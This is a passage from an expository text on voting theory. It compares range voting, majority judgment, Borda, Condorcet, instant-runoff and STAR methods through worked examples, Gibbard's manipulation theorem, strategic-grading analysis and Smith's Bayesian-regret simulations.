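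The political scientist Robert Dahl raised the underlying issue in 1956, when he asked whether rules could stop an apathetic majority from overriding a passionate minority. Balinski and Laraki present majority judgment as a partial solution, but they also give an example that resembles Dahl's case and in which the minority still loses:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 voters, each | Excellent | Poor |
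| 4 voters, each | Fair | Good |

B's median is Good and A's is Fair, so B wins under both majority judgment and majority rule. The two rules must agree here because the candidates are polarized. But range voting elects A by 23 to 15 if Excellent, Good, Fair and Poor are worth 5, 3, 2 and 1 points. Dahl's concern for strong feelings therefore supports adding grades more than taking their median.

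Majority rule can also hide how little voters like either candidate. Balinski and Laraki cite a Pew Research Center survey taken just before the 2016 US presidential election, in which 45% of registered voters thought Hillary Clinton would be a poor or terrible president and 55% thought so of Donald Trump. Kemm points out that when two candidates are both acceptable and most voters see no difference between them but still have to choose, the result may be close to a lottery. Grade ballots reveal both situations, but a council could publish the grades and still use majority rule to choose the winner.

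Darlington argues that anyone who accepts majority rule for two candidates is led almost automatically to electing the Condorcet winner when there are more, because that candidate wins every two-way race. Many theorists don't draw this conclusion. Darlington notes that when Jean-François Laslier asked 22 of them which methods they would recommend, approval voting and instant-runoff voting got the most support, and neither always elects the Condorcet winner.

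Darlington's own case against independence of irrelevant alternatives also raises a doubt about always electing the Condorcet winner. In a league of three teams, A wins all nine games against B, B wins all nine against C, and C beats A by 5 games to 4. Most people would make A the champion, with 13 wins to B's nine and C's five. If officials then disqualified B and ignored its games, C would be champion. Darlington concludes that games against B are evidence about how A and C compare. But if results against a third team can outweigh C's win over A, one needs a further argument to show that results against other candidates should never outweigh a narrow majority for a Condorcet winner.

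### What each count assumes about grades

Critics of range voting object to the power it gives a passionate minority, as in Dahl's case, where three voters outvote four. They also object that adding grades assumes equal steps between them. If Excellent, Good, Fair and Poor were worth 10, 9, 1 and 0 points instead, B would win that election by 36 to 34.

A supporter of range voting can reply that the numbers don't have to measure anything. Voters know that every point adds the same amount to a candidate's total, so they can treat points as votes and decide how many to give. This answers the objection about unequal steps, but it weakens the claim that the winner has the highest total utility.

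In *The Borda Majority Count*, Zahid and de Swart propose a compromise. Voters grade in a common language, as in majority judgment, but the lowest grade earns no points, the next earns one, and so on, and the highest total wins. Every grade then affects the result, and voters can't hurt their preferred candidate by turning out. But the count treats the steps between grades as equal, so it is open to the same objection as range voting. *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair*, de Swart's later exposition of Balinski and Laraki's work, repeats the argument that majority rule ignores how strongly voters feel, even with only two candidates.

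A median avoids assigning points, but its results still depend on how finely the scale divides opinion. Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule satisfying their axioms for grade ballots can always keep the same ranking when neighbouring grades merge. If the seven grades of the 2012 poll became two, with Good or better counting as approval, Le Pen would beat Poutou by 32.16% to 13.71%, the reverse of the majority judgment order. Merging grades cannot reverse the order of a pair in which one candidate's grades dominate the other's. Such pairs made up 34 of the 45 in that poll, and 50 of the 66 in a 2007 experiment in the French town of Orsay.

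The legal scholar Paul Edelman objects to grading politicians at all. In a 2012 review that Balinski and Laraki quote, he imagines two voters who agree on every fact about a candidate, including the candidate's position on abortion. One favours abortion rights and the other opposes them, so one grades the candidate Excellent and the other Reject. Edelman asks in what sense such grades could be objective.

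Balinski and Laraki answer that juries are subjective too. In a famous wine tasting in Paris in 1976, eleven experts gave one wine grades ranging from 2 to 17 out of 20. Balinski and Laraki add that rankings are no easier to compare, because a voter's first choice may be someone they admire or merely the least bad candidate. These points don't remove the difference Edelman describes, because wine judges are trying to assess the same quality, while his two voters want different things from a president.

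### Which disagreements evidence can settle

In *Electoral Systems*, Felsenthal and Machover limit the theorist's professional role to working out the technical properties of voting methods, including how likely their failures are. Several of these disputes are about facts of this kind. Researchers can estimate how often extra voters would cause their preferred candidate to lose, or how often a candidate with dominating grades would lose a majority vote. They can also study whether voters understand "Good" in the same way, although it is harder to test whether the step from Good to Excellent is worth as much to one person as to another.

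Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the facts. Suppose 100 voters give honest grades on a scale they all understand and whose steps are equal:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 51 voters, each | 10 | 9 |
| 49 voters, each | 0 | 9 |
| **Median** | **10** | **9** |
| **Total** | **510** | **900** |

A wins under majority rule and majority judgment, and B wins under range voting. Someone who thinks an election should carry out the majority's wishes will choose A, as will someone who thinks it should record the majority's judgment of each candidate's merit, since 51 voters consider A worth a 10. But for someone who thinks an election should leave the voters as a whole as well off as possible, B is clearly better, because the 51 lose one point each and the other 49 gain nine each.

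## Game theory of strategic grading

The last example assumed honest grades. Under range voting, the 51 voters who give A a 10 and B a 9 can elect A by lowering B to 0. B's total falls from 900 to 441, and A wins with 510. Even if the other 49 voters raise B from 9 to 10, B reaches only 490. The majority elects its favorite, but its ballots no longer show that it likes B almost as much as A.

### Gibbard's theorem

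The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that all significant voting systems that don't involve chance are open to such tactics. His main theorem concerns game forms, in which each player has a set of choices and a rule turns everybody's choices into an outcome.

Gibbard proved that if three or more outcomes are possible, every straightforward game form has a dictator. Vlek defines both terms in *Allan Gibbard*. A game form is straightforward if every player, whatever their preferences, has a choice at least as good as any other no matter what the other players do. A dictator is a player who can bring about any outcome no matter what the other players do.

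Filling in grades counts as a choice under Gibbard's theorem, so the theorem also covers range voting and majority judgment (Electowiki, *Gibbard's theorem*). Suppose a range voter, grading from 0 to 5, prefers B to C and C to A. Giving B a 5 and A a 0 is always best. But the voter should give C a 0 if the race is between B and C, and a 5 if it is between C and A. No grade for C is best in both cases, so the voter has to guess how others will vote.

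Smith describes two methods from Gibbard's later work that use chance and under which voting honestly is always the best strategy. One draws a single ballot at random and elects that voter's favourite. The other draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard thought both left too much to chance, and the first can elect a candidate with only one supporter.

### The best range ballot in a large election

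A single ballot changes the result only if two candidates are tied for first place, or nearly so. Smith therefore weighs each pair of candidates by the chance of such a tie. Let *U*<sub>a</sub> be the utility a voter gets if candidate *a* wins, *x*<sub>a</sub> the grade the voter gives *a*, and *p*<sub>ab</sub> a number proportional to the chance that *a* and *b* tie for first. The best ballot maximizes the sum, over all pairs of candidates, of

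*p*<sub>ab</sub> (*U*<sub>a</sub> − *U*<sub>b</sub>)(*x*<sub>a</sub> − *x*<sub>b</sub>).

The middle factor is what the voter gains if *a* wins instead of *b*. The last is how many more points the voter gives *a* than *b*. A 10-point gap can overturn about ten times as many close results as a 1-point gap, so the chance of tipping the election grows in proportion to the gap.

In this sum, each grade *x*<sub>a</sub> is multiplied by the total of *p*<sub>ab</sub>(*U*<sub>a</sub> − *U*<sub>b</sub>) over all the other candidates *b*. This multiplier doesn't depend on any of the voter's grades, so a grade between the top and bottom is never better than both. The voter should give *a* the top grade if the multiplier is positive, because every extra point for *a* helps, and the bottom grade if it is negative.

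Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 0 to a voter. The voter should give A the top grade and C the bottom grade. B's multiplier is −4*p*<sub>AB</sub> + 6*p*<sub>BC</sub>. If a tie between A and B is as likely as a tie between B and C, the multiplier is positive and B should get the top grade. If the tie between A and B is twice as likely, the multiplier is negative and B should get the bottom grade.

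When all ties are equally likely, a voter should give the top grade to every candidate who is better than average and the bottom grade to the rest. But in Smith's model of a large election, voters have seen accurate polls, and some ties are far more likely than others. The voter should then start with the two leading candidates, giving the better one the top grade and the other the bottom grade. Each remaining candidate, in poll order, gets the top grade if better than the average of everyone ahead in the polls, and the bottom grade otherwise. This shortcut assumes that the poll's margins of error have a simple symmetrical form.

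Smith applies the same reasoning to the Borda count, where the voter hands out the highest or lowest number of points still available. One of his examples has five candidates, listed here in poll order:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the voter | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Average utility of those ahead | | | 6 | 4.33 | 4.5 |
| Best range ballot | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
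| Best Borda ballot | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The Borda ballot gives the voter's least favourite candidate two points, more than it gives two candidates the voter likes better. The range ballot has no such reversal, but it uses only the highest and lowest scores. If everyone votes this way, range voting becomes approval voting.

A voter's favourite is better than any average of the other candidates, so a strategic voter always gives the favourite the top grade, even when that candidate has no chance of winning. This never hurts the voter, because raising one candidate's grade and leaving the rest alone can only change the result by making that candidate win. The same is true under majority judgment.

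With three candidates, Smith's strategy never scores a worse candidate above a better one, though it always gives two of them the same score. With four candidates, it can score a worse one higher. For example, if the candidates in poll order are worth 0, 9, 100 and 11 to the voter, the best ballot is −1, +1, +1, −1. The voter supports the second candidate to stop the first, but opposes the slightly better fourth candidate, who might beat the third.

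Such ballots can produce a poor result. Smith constructs an election with six candidates in which every voter prefers C to E, but three quarters of the voters give E the top grade and only one quarter give it to C. E was fifth in the polls, so this outcome would surprise everyone, and a new poll would lead people to vote differently.

Polls can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose they show A and B in the lead, and 73% of voters prefer A to B. If voters grade strategically, that 73% give A the top grade. They give it to C, the Condorcet winner, only if they think C is better than the average of A and B. If 51% of all voters think so, A wins easily and C is out of contention, as the polls predicted.

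The exact strategy depends on how confident voters are in the polls. Smith's tiny probabilities, such as the 10<sup>−90</sup> chance of deciding a 51-to-49 race, assume that voters know how the electorate leans. If every possible lean is equally likely, he calculates, the chance is roughly one divided by the number of voters. In that case, ties involving lesser candidates matter more. Extreme grades are still best, but a voter may have to move the line between the candidates who get the top grade and those who get the bottom one.

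### Smith's uniqueness theorem

Smith uses this strategy to argue that range voting is the best of the methods that add up points. His theorem covers methods in which each voter submits one list of numbers from a fixed, bounded set, the candidate with the highest total wins, and the rules treat all candidates alike. It does not cover instant-runoff voting, Condorcet methods or majority judgment.

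The theorem assumes a fixed number of candidates, limits on how much the election can matter to anyone, and an electorate that grows without bound. It then makes two demands. The first is that voters who follow the best strategy can still express information about at least *c* − 1 pairs of candidates, where *c* is the number of candidates. The second is that at least one of these conditions holds:

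- The set of permitted ballots is as large as possible, given a limit on the gap between any two grades.
- The average of any two permitted ballots is also permitted, and a strategic voter can always give any candidate the maximum.
- Voters can report their utilities honestly, stretched to fill the scale.

Only range voting meets both demands, apart from changes that make no difference, such as adding the same number to every grade.

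The proof starts from the fact that a strategic voter first makes the gap between the two frontrunners as wide as possible. Under plurality voting, this determines the whole ballot. Under the Borda count with three candidates, the frontrunners get 2 and 0, so the third candidate must get 1, whatever the voter thinks of that candidate. A ballot can carry further information only if many different ballots have the same maximum gap between the frontrunners. Applying this requirement to one pair of candidates after another leads to a set of ballots limited only by the largest gap allowed between two grades, which is range voting.

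"Best" here means letting voters express the most information, which is different from electing the best candidate. Approval voting falls short of this standard only because it lacks intermediate grades, which Smith's strategic voters don't use. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer range voting to approval voting only if some voters choose not to exaggerate.

### Whether a longer scale matters

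Dhillon and Mertens had suspected that voters who want the most influence would turn a scale from 0 to 1 into approval voting. Núñez and Laslier proved a general version of this for large elections in *Preference Intensity Representation*. In the equilibria they study, each voter casts a best ballot given which ties seem likely, and the resulting totals are consistent with those expectations.

Suppose 100 like-minded voters grade three candidates 2, 1 and 0. This ballot is halfway between (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and its expected benefit is the average of theirs. If no ballot does better, the other two must be equally good. So 50 of the voters could cast one and 50 the other without changing the totals of 200, 100 and 0. Nobody's expectations would change, and the same candidate would win.

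Every equilibrium with intermediate grades therefore has a counterpart with only extreme grades, so evaluative voting has the same equilibrium winners as approval voting, however many grades it offers. Cumulative voting is equivalent to plurality voting in the same way, because a ballot that splits its points is a mixture of ballots that each give all their points to one candidate. In *Overstating*, an earlier working paper, Núñez and Laslier suggest that these equivalences help explain why elections usually limit what voters can express.

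The result fails in small groups. Núñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters who grade A, B and C from 0 to 2. One of them values the candidates at 0, 6 and 1, and gives A a 0 and B a 2. Another voter is equally likely to give B a 0, 1 or 2. The remaining ballots are fixed, and a random draw breaks ties. The first voter's expected benefit depends on the grade for C:

| Grade for C | If B gets 0 | If B gets 1 | If B gets 2 | Average benefit |
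|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins: 0 | A wins: 0 | A and B tie: 3 | 1 |
| 1 | A and C tie: 0.5 | A and C tie: 0.5 | All three tie: 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 2 | C wins: 1 | C wins: 1 | C wins: 1 | 1 |

The voter's best grade for C is the middle one, because the first point creates a tie and the second breaks it. In a large electorate, by contrast, the second point would have about the same chance of mattering as the first.

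### Pushing a median

Majority judgment uses the median grade, so a voter can't always change a candidate's result by exaggerating. In the earlier five-voter example, B's grades are 5, 5, 3, 2 and 0, with a median of 3. Voter 4 thinks B deserves a 2, but changing that grade to a 0 leaves the median at 3, because both grades are below it. Raising the grade above 3 would move the median further from 2. With averages, Voter 4 could lower B's result from 3.0 to 2.6 by writing 0.

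The same reasoning works for any order function, which takes the *k*-th highest grade for some fixed *k*. By changing their grade, a voter who honestly graded above the final grade can only lower it, and one who graded below can only raise it, so neither can bring it closer to the grade they think right. A voter who only wants the final grade to be as close as possible to that grade therefore does best by grading honestly. This makes the order functions strategy-proof-in-grading, and Balinski and Laraki prove that no other methods that satisfy their axioms have this property.

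Hervé Moulin found a larger family of such rules in 1980. Laraki and Varloot (2021) explain in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* that each rule in the family that treats voters alike takes the median of the *n* voters' grades and *n* + 1 fixed "phantom" grades. With five voters, three phantoms at the bottom of the scale and three at the top cancel out, leaving the ordinary median. Honest grading is also a voter's best strategy when phantoms lie in the middle of the scale. But the final grade may then be a phantom, so it can stay the same even when every voter raises their grade slightly. Balinski and Laraki's axioms rule this out.

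Balinski and Laraki also measure how many voters could move a final grade. They add the number who could raise it to the number who could lower it, in the worst case. Voters 1, 2 and 3 could each lower B's median, and Voters 3, 4 and 5 could each raise it, for a total of six. For any order function, the total is at most *n* + 1, because only a voter who gave the final grade can move it in both directions. For the average it can reach 2*n*, since any voter whose grade isn't at an end of the scale can do so.

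In the worst case, the median lets fewer voters manipulate the final grade than other order functions do. If the final grade were the lowest of five, at most one voter could raise it, but any of the five could lower it, and all of them might want to. With the median of five different grades, at most three voters can raise it and at most three can lower it. Balinski and Laraki prove that rules based on the middle grades minimize the risk of manipulation when nobody knows which way voters want to push the grade.

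Voters usually care more about who wins than about the exact grades. A rule is strategy-proof-in-ranking if a voter who grades A above B, but sees B finish above A, can neither raise A's final grade nor lower B's. Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule satisfying their axioms has this property. Under an order function, however, such a voter can do at most one of these. To raise A's final grade, the voter must have graded A no higher than that grade. To lower B's, the voter must have graded B no lower than B's final grade. If both were true, the voter would have graded B above A, because B's final grade is higher than A's. If final grades are averages, the voter can often do both.

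### One dishonest ballot among five

These limits don't prevent a single voter from changing the winner. Here are the five voters' honest grades again:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Voter 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The first three voters all like B best, and any of them can get B elected:

| Change | Range voting | Majority judgment |
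|---|---|---|
| None | C wins, 16 to B's 15 | A wins the tie-break against B |
| Voter 3 raises B from 3 to 5 | B wins, 17 to C's 16 | B wins, with a median of 5 to A's 3 |
| Voter 1 lowers A from 3 to 0 | C wins, as before | B wins the tie-break against A |
| Voter 1 lowers C from 2 to 0 | B wins, 15 to 14 for A and C | A wins, as before |

Voter 2 can use the same tactics as Voter 1. Each voter has to know who the main rival is, which here is C under range voting and A under majority judgment.

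Voter 1's success under majority judgment shows that the theorems about how many voters can move a final grade don't cover the tie-break, which often decides elections with few grades. A's grades are 4, 3, 3, 3 and 1, so no single voter can move A's median. But lowering one of the 3s to 0 reduces A's second majority-grade from 3 to 1, below B's 2.

If Voter 3 raises B to 5, Voter 4, who supports C, can respond by lowering B from 2 to 0, and C wins again under range voting by 16 to 15. This doesn't work under majority judgment, because three of the five voters now give B a 5, so B's median stays at 5. A majority that gives its candidate the top grade and everyone else a lower one always wins under majority judgment, but under range voting it can be sure of winning only if it also gives the other candidates low enough grades.

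### When only some voters exaggerate

If all voters exaggerate, they at least have equal influence, but if only some do, they have more influence than the rest. A range voter who gives the two leading candidates 7 and 5 moves the margin between them by two points, so it takes five such voters to balance one who gives them 0 and 10. The advocacy group FairVote, in *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections*, argues that strategic voters will "always" have a significant advantage over less informed ones under approval voting, and rejects range voting for similar reasons. "Always" is too strong, because exaggeration can backfire. A voter who gives both a first and a second choice the top grade, to stop a third candidate, doesn't affect the margin between the first two if the race turns out to be between them.

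Darlington tests how few voters exaggerating their grades could overturn a landslide. In his artificial election, 999 voters are spread along a political line in a bell curve, with A at the centre and B slightly to one side. Voters give higher grades to candidates closer to them. 551 prefer A and 448 prefer B. Voters at the far end of B's side then switch to giving B the highest grade that anyone gave honestly, and A the lowest. Nine of them are enough to elect B under range voting, and 14 under majority judgment.

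The result depends on honest voters using very little of the scale. The candidates are so close together that no honest voter's grades for them differ by more than 0.257 points, while the exaggerators' grades differ by about 3.35. If everyone stretched their grades to fill the scale, A would win by 551 to 448 under either rule. Darlington also lets only B's side exaggerate. His example therefore shows how vulnerable voters are when they give the two main candidates similar grades and a few opponents exaggerate.

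Majority judgment protects some voters from this. Of B's 448 supporters, 80 grade A below A's median and B above B's median. They gain nothing by exaggerating, because their mild grades affect the two medians as much as extreme ones would. But another 198 grade both candidates above their medians, and 170 grade both below. These voters can help B only by moving a grade across a median.

### Two allied candidates

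Strategy becomes harder when two candidates appeal to the same voters. The political scientist Jack Nagel described this problem in approval voting in 2007 and named it the "Burr dilemma". Suppose 30 voters like X best and Y second, another 30 like Y best and X second, and 40 want only Z. If the first 60 approve of both X and Y, those two tie at 60 and Z has 40. X and Y then each have a reason to ask a few supporters not to approve of the other. But if 25 supporters on each side do so, X and Y have 35 approvals each and Z wins with 40.

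The name comes from the US presidential election of 1800, when Thomas Jefferson and his running mate Aaron Burr tied in the Electoral College. Nagel regards the early elections as a variant of approval voting, because each elector cast two equal votes. *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800*, a page on Smith's website, objects that real approval voting does not limit voters to two candidates. Tom Smith and Warren D. Smith add that the allies in 1800 both finished ahead of their opponents, so the feud Nagel fears did not make them lose the election. They accept that approval voting has the problem, and think it could plausibly have changed the result in Portugal in 1986.

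Their solution is range voting, which lets a voter give one ally 99 and the other 97. If both camps do this, X and Y each get 5,880 points and Z gets 3,960. X and Y would still beat Z if each camp gave the other's candidate an average of 34. Majority judgment also allows a small difference, such as Excellent for one ally and Very Good for the other. X and Y would then have a median of Very Good, while Z's would be the lowest grade.

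A longer scale lets voters grade an ally high while giving up little, but they are still tempted to grade the ally low. An X supporter who gives Y a 97 moves the margin between the allies by two points in X's favor, while giving Y a 0 would move it by 99. If more than 20 voters in each camp give the other ally the bottom grade, Z wins under approval voting, range voting and majority judgment.

Nagel suggested instant-runoff voting as an alternative, but it has a similar problem. *Phenomenon like "Burr Dilemma" for IRV (instant runoff voting)*, also on Smith's website, gives an imaginary election with 59 voters:

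| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 20 | Hamilton, Jefferson, Burr |
| 10 | Jefferson, Hamilton, Burr |
| 29 | Burr, Jefferson, Hamilton |

Jefferson drops out first, and Hamilton beats Burr by 30 to 29. If ten of Burr's supporters put Jefferson first instead, Burr drops out and Jefferson beats Hamilton by 39 to 20. Those ten voters prefer this result, but they can get it only by ranking their favourite below someone else, which a range voter never needs to do.

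### Strategy under other methods

Plurality voters face this choice whenever their favourite is not one of the two leading candidates. Myatt (2007) discusses the 1970 Senate election in New York, where the conservative James Buckley defeated two liberals, Charles Goodell and Richard Ottinger. The liberals together received 3,605,704 votes, enough to beat Buckley if their supporters had agreed on one candidate.

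Under the Borda count, voters can "bury" a strong rival by ranking weak candidates above them. Darlington imagines six candidates, with A and B far ahead of the other four. Voters prefer A to B by 55% to 45%. A supporter of B who moves A from second place to last increases B's margin over A on that ballot by four points, which has the same effect as adding four new voters for B. If only 6% of B's supporters do this, B wins.

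Burying can also work under Condorcet methods, by creating a false cycle. One such method, minimax, elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Suppose the honest rankings are:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 42 | A, B, C |
| 46 | B, A, C |
| 12 | C, A, B |

A is the Condorcet winner and beats B by 54 to 46. If all of B's supporters switch to ranking B first, C second and A last, C beats A by 58 to 42, while B still beats C by 88 to 12. B then wins under minimax because B's only defeat is the smallest of the three. This works only if at least 43 of the 46 take part. If A's supporters respond by ranking B last, C beats both rivals and wins, although 88 of the 100 voters like C least. Darlington considers strategic voting a minor danger under minimax because it needs many participants, accurate information and special circumstances such as a cycle.

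The runoff in STAR voting gives voters a reason not to exaggerate. A voter who gives both finalists a 5 doesn't affect the runoff, so voters have an incentive to score candidates differently. B already wins the five-voter example under STAR, so B's supporters have no need to exaggerate.

C's supporters still do. If Voter 4 lowers B from 2 to 0, B's total drops to 13, one less than A's. C then faces A in the runoff and wins by three votes to two. Voter 3 can undo this by raising B from 3 to 5, which puts B back in the runoff. Exaggeration can therefore still decide the finalists under STAR. A party might also fill both places in the runoff by running two similar candidates. Voters whose favourite would reach the runoff but lose can gain by lowering that favourite's grade, if this lets in a compromise candidate who would win.

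## Computer simulations of elections

Researchers use computer simulations to estimate how often a voting rule elects a poor candidate and how much voters lose when it does. A theorem can show only that this sometimes happens, and real elections don't provide the estimates because nobody knows what each result was worth to each voter. In a simulation, researchers create artificial voters whose utilities they know exactly.

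### From random utilities to regret

The program first draws a random utility for every voter and candidate. It turns these utilities into ballots, using some assumption about how people vote, and counts the ballots. It then compares the winner with the candidate who has the highest total utility. The gap between their totals is the regret of that election. Suppose three voters have these utilities:

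| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Voter 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **1.8** | **2.1** | **0.6** |

Under plurality voting, A wins by two votes to one, and the regret is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3. If the voters stretch their utilities to fill a scale from 0 to 1, B wins under range voting by 2.35 points to 2, and the regret is 0. Majority judgment elects A on the same ballots because A's median is 1 and B's is 0.75. The regret is again 0.3.

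A rule's Bayesian regret is its average regret over a large number of random elections. Only a rule that always elects the candidate with the highest total utility has a Bayesian regret of zero.

### Smith's 144 settings

Smith compared 31 systems in this way. Some are the same rule with different voter strategies, and others are baselines, such as picking a winner at random. The elections had 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 voters and two to five candidates.

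The simulations draw utilities in six ways. In the simplest, each utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In four others, voters and candidates take positions on one to four issues, and each utility depends on how well the voter's positions match the candidate's, with a random amount added. The last draws utilities from a bell curve. Together these choices make 144 settings, and each regret figure is an average over at least 666,666 elections.

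These are the results for 20 voters, four candidates and independent random utilities:

| | Honest voters | Strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 0.067 | 0.279 |
| Borda count | 0.140 | 0.647 |
| Approval voting | 0.179 | 0.279 |
| Copeland's method | 0.186 | 0.639 |
| Condorcet, least reversal | 0.212 | 0.711 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.276 | 0.743 |
| Plurality voting | 0.377 | 0.743 |

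Picking a winner at random has a regret of 1.330. The least-reversal method elects the candidate who needs the smallest change in the head-to-head results to become the Condorcet winner. Honest range voters stretch their utilities to fill the scale, and honest approval voters approve every candidate they consider better than average. Strategic voters use the methods in the previous section, so range and approval voting have the same regret.

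Range voting had the lowest regret, or tied for the lowest, in all 144 settings, both when all voters were honest and when all were strategic. With three to five candidates, plurality voting had 3 to 10 times as much regret as range voting among honest voters and 2.3 to 3 times as much among strategic ones.

With only two candidates, every serious method in this setting has a regret of 0.142. Range voting with stretched ballots is then equivalent to majority rule, which elects the candidate with the lower total utility in about 10% of elections. With five candidates, honest range voting's regret falls to 0.049, while plurality's rises to 0.486. Stretching probably does less harm with more candidates because the gap between a voter's best and worst candidates varies less from voter to voter.

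Majority judgment is missing from the study because Balinski and Laraki proposed it seven years later. The most similar system in the study is Bucklin voting, which counts first choices, then adds second choices, and so on until a majority supports some candidate. With honest voters, it has a regret of 0.267, close to that of instant-runoff voting. This is weak evidence about majority judgment, since Bucklin voters rank the candidates instead of grading them.

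### Two arbitrary front-runners

Strategic voters need to know who is leading. In Smith's program, the polls always show candidate 1 ahead, followed by candidate 2, and so on. He reasoned that because the utilities are random, any order is as likely as any other. But this makes the polls independent of what the simulated voters think. The two front-runners are in effect a random pair, and may be the two worst candidates.

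In most of the strategies Smith tested for the ranked methods, voters put their preferred front-runner first and the other front-runner last. He proved that, if enough people vote this way and there are no ties, plurality voting, instant-runoff voting, Copeland's method, Black's method and the least-reversal method all elect whichever front-runner the majority prefers.

More than half the voters put this candidate first, so the candidate beats everyone head to head and every Condorcet method must elect them. Under instant-runoff voting, the two front-runners share all the first-place votes, so they both remain until the last round, where the majority's favorite wins.

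In the report's first example, strategic voting can elect D under all of these methods even though all 21 voters prefer B to D. Suppose the polls put A and D in the lead, followed by B. The 13 voters who prefer D to A rank D first and A last, and D wins. Under range voting, the same 13 would give the top grade to both B and D, because they like B better than either front-runner. B would at least tie with D, and would finish ahead of D if any of the other eight voters also gave B the top grade.

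The regret figures show the collapse. One of the 31 systems picks two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. With four candidates, it has a regret of 0.742, practically the same as strategic plurality and instant-runoff voting. A page on Smith's website, *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, converts some results into percentages, where a random winner scores 0%. Strategic plurality and instant-runoff voting both score 39.07% in one model and 39.21% in another.

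The theorem is a fair warning about what could happen if money or habit decides which candidates look viable. But the strategic column of the table measures how well each method performs when polls are unrelated to voters' opinions. If polls reflected those opinions, the front-runners would usually be good candidates, and the ranked methods would do better.

Smith thought his simulation, if anything, favored the ranked methods. Their best strategies are unknown, so his voters ranked everyone except the front-runners honestly, and he assumed that fully strategic voters would produce more regret. He cites the Borda count as support, but with four candidates, the fully strategic Borda strategy has less regret (0.647) than the partly honest one (1.036). With three candidates, the two strategies should produce identical ballots, because the third candidate can only go in the middle, yet the table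 lists regrets of 0.800 for the partly honest strategy and 0.507 for the fully strategic one, so at least one of these figures seems to be wrong.

### The benchmark and the voters' honesty

The choice of measure also favours range voting. Bayesian regret measures how far the winner's total utility falls short of the highest possible, and honest range voters report their utilities, stretched to fit the scale. Adding up their scores therefore comes close to calculating total utility itself. Smith criticised earlier studies for scoring voting rules by how often they elect the Condorcet winner, a measure he called "intentionally contrived" to favour Condorcet methods. A similar objection applies to his own measure, although he can answer that an election ought to maximise total utility.

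His comparisons also assume that people are equally honest under every rule, and the ranking of the rules can change if they aren't. In the table, honest voters using the least-reversal method produce less regret than strategic range voters, 0.212 to 0.279, and honest Borda voters produce only half as much as the strategic range voters. Smith acknowledged that a Condorcet method could come out ahead if voters wrongly believed that honesty was always the best strategy under it, a mistake he had once made himself. Even voters who know better may vote tactically less often under Condorcet methods, because doing so takes more coordination and can backfire.

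Strategic range voting does well partly because it preserves most of a voter's opinions. Smith's strategic voters scored a candidate they liked less above one they liked more on only about one ballot in 36 with four candidates, and about one in 15 with five.

Terrill Bouricius, who favoured instant-runoff voting, raised a different objection. Many local elections have no polls, so approval voters can't tell whether supporting a second choice will block a candidate they oppose or defeat their favourite. He expected instant-runoff voters in the same position to give up on tactics and rank honestly. Smith compared honest instant-runoff voters with approval voters who have no polls and approve of every candidate better than average. The approval voters produced less regret in every setting with at least ten voters. In the table above, the figures are 0.179 for approval voting and 0.276 for instant-runoff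 voting.

### Voters who misjudge the candidates

Steven Brams doubted that range voting would work as well with poorly informed voters. Smith therefore added random errors to the utilities that voters used to fill in their ballots, while still judging the winners by the true utilities. These are the regrets for 200 voters and four candidates:

| | No errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, honest | 0.215 | 3.123 |
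| Plurality voting, honest | 1.259 | 3.388 |
| Range voting, strategic | 0.854 | 3.285 |
| Plurality voting, strategic | 2.323 | 3.685 |

When voters make large errors in judging the candidates, range voting still has the lowest regret, but its advantage nearly disappears. Honest plurality voting has only 8% more regret than range voting in this case, compared with almost six times as much when voters judge the candidates correctly. Choosing a winner at random gives a regret of 4.213, and range voting's regret is only about a quarter lower.

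These errors are extreme, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 0.99, compared with about 0.29 for the true utilities. Smith found the same but weaker pattern with errors half as large. In another version, voters knew some candidates better than others, and range voting again had the least regret.

### Voter satisfaction efficiency

Jameson Quinn, a statistician, later turned regret into a percentage. A page by the Center for Election Science, a group that Quinn helped to run, defines voter satisfaction efficiency, or VSE, as

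VSE = 1 − (regret of the method) / (regret of a random winner).

A perfect method scores 100%, and choosing the winner at random scores 0%. In Smith's table, range voting scores 95% with honest voters and 79% with strategic ones, while plurality voting scores 72% and 44%.

Quinn's main change was to make the artificial electorate more realistic. If voters' utilities are drawn independently at random, all candidates are about equally good, which produces too many near-ties. A common alternative places voters and candidates on a political map and gives voters more utility from candidates closer to them. But if opinions follow a bell curve around one centre, majority cycles almost never occur. Quinn's model divides voters into clusters separately for different groups of issues, so two voters may belong to the same camp on social issues and to opposing camps on foreign policy.

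About half of the elections in this model are easy, because the Condorcet winner also has the most first choices. About 2% have a cycle. In another 9%, the Condorcet winner would come third in a runoff among the top three, which is a problem for instant-runoff voting. About 7% resemble the Burr dilemma, where two allied candidates need each other's supporters. The simulation probably understates how hard these last cases are, because its voters can't react to what they expect their allies to do.

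Quinn tested both range voting and majority judgment, with voters who were all honest, all strategic, or strategic only if they supported the runner-up. He had hoped to find support for median methods like majority judgment, but the results led him to favor STAR voting. In *A Voting Theory Primer For Rationalists*, he credits range and approval voting with "VSE advantages" but prefers methods that add a runoff, such as STAR, because they work better when allied candidates compete.

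### Polls that reflect opinion

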